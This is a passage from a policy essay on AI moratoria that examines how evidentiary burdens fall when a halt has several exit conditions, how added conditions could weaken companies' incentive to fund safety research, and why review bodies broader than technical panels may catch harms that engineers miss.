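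A moratorium can leave the burden of proof with people who can't meet it, whether it has one reason or several. Sanders's bill, which has several, does this to data center builders, who can't regulate other companies' AI products. California's utilities are in the same position under a moratorium with only one official reason. Seven European governments demanded proof from seed companies that would have been just as impossible to provide if safety had been the only concern. Texas had several concerns but asked developers only for facts about their own projects.

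If Hay and Spier's model were applied to each harm separately, developers would probably have to supply model tests, employers payroll data and the police search records. Some unfairness would remain, because if the police hid their records, the moratorium would continue and the developers would bear the consequences. They could fairly complain, but people who think surveillance alone justifies the moratorium could answer that the danger remains no matter who is to blame. No study appears to test how assigning evidence this way works in moratoria.

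Developers might also invest less in safety evidence if it couldn't end the halt by itself. Suppose a company can spend $50 million on research that has a 60% chance of meeting the safety condition, and resuming work would be worth $200 million to it. If safety is the only condition, the expected return is 0.6 × $200 million, or $120 million, so the research is worthwhile. If the halt also depends on jobs, liberty and security, and governments have an independent 70% chance of resolving each, the expected return falls to 0.6 × 0.7³ × $200 million, or about $41 million, which is less than the research costs.

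The cases give only weak support to the worry that companies spend less on safety when a moratorium has more conditions. California's state agencies left new reactors out of their planning models because of the moratorium, which shows that people may not collect evidence when it can't change the answer. But these agencies weren't developers, and the moratorium had only one exit condition. Facial recognition vendors kept improving their software while cities and companies halted its use, since they had other customers. Origin Genomics is studying the safety of embryo editing even though American regulators may not look at the results. Nobody seems to have measured whether adding conditions changes what companies spend on safety.

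AI companies would also still have some reasons to invest, because they would keep selling weaker models to customers who want them to be reliable. The risk of underinvestment is greater for research that matters only for superintelligence, which might earn nothing until the moratorium ended. Governments could pay for that research themselves, or reward it by allowing some uses before the last condition was met.

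### What a technical review would leave out

There is a good case for mixing reasons despite these risks, because a panel of engineers would ask only about what engineers can test. The catch formula for whales couldn't expose false catch records, so the demand for inspectors had to come from governments that distrusted the whalers. The Swiss research program also studied the benefits of genetically modified crops, which a review limited to health and the environment would have left out.

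No score for facial recognition software would have shown how Detroit detectives used a witness against Robert Williams. In the debate over genome editing, people who cared about consent and equality brought in members of the public, while scientists might have limited the discussion to mutation rates.

The dispute over METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is a small example from AI. Byrne's committee, which covers business and trade as well as science, asked to see the evidence on behalf of its constituents. Its members may understand less about training models than METR's staff, but they can question employers and ministers, and voters can remove them. A council of only AI researchers would lack that power and that accountability, and would have little reason to ask about wages.

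Wider evidence helps only if somebody has to use it, and Congress could ignore the quarterly reports in Sanders's bill. The EU's 2015 directive on genetically modified crops is a better model, because it leaves safety to EU scientists and local effects to national governments. An AI moratorium could similarly have labor ministries assess effects on employment and courts assess surveillance, and require whoever makes the final decision to respond to their findings in writing. Those bodies could then inform the decision without each having a veto, though workers might reasonably want more than a written response.
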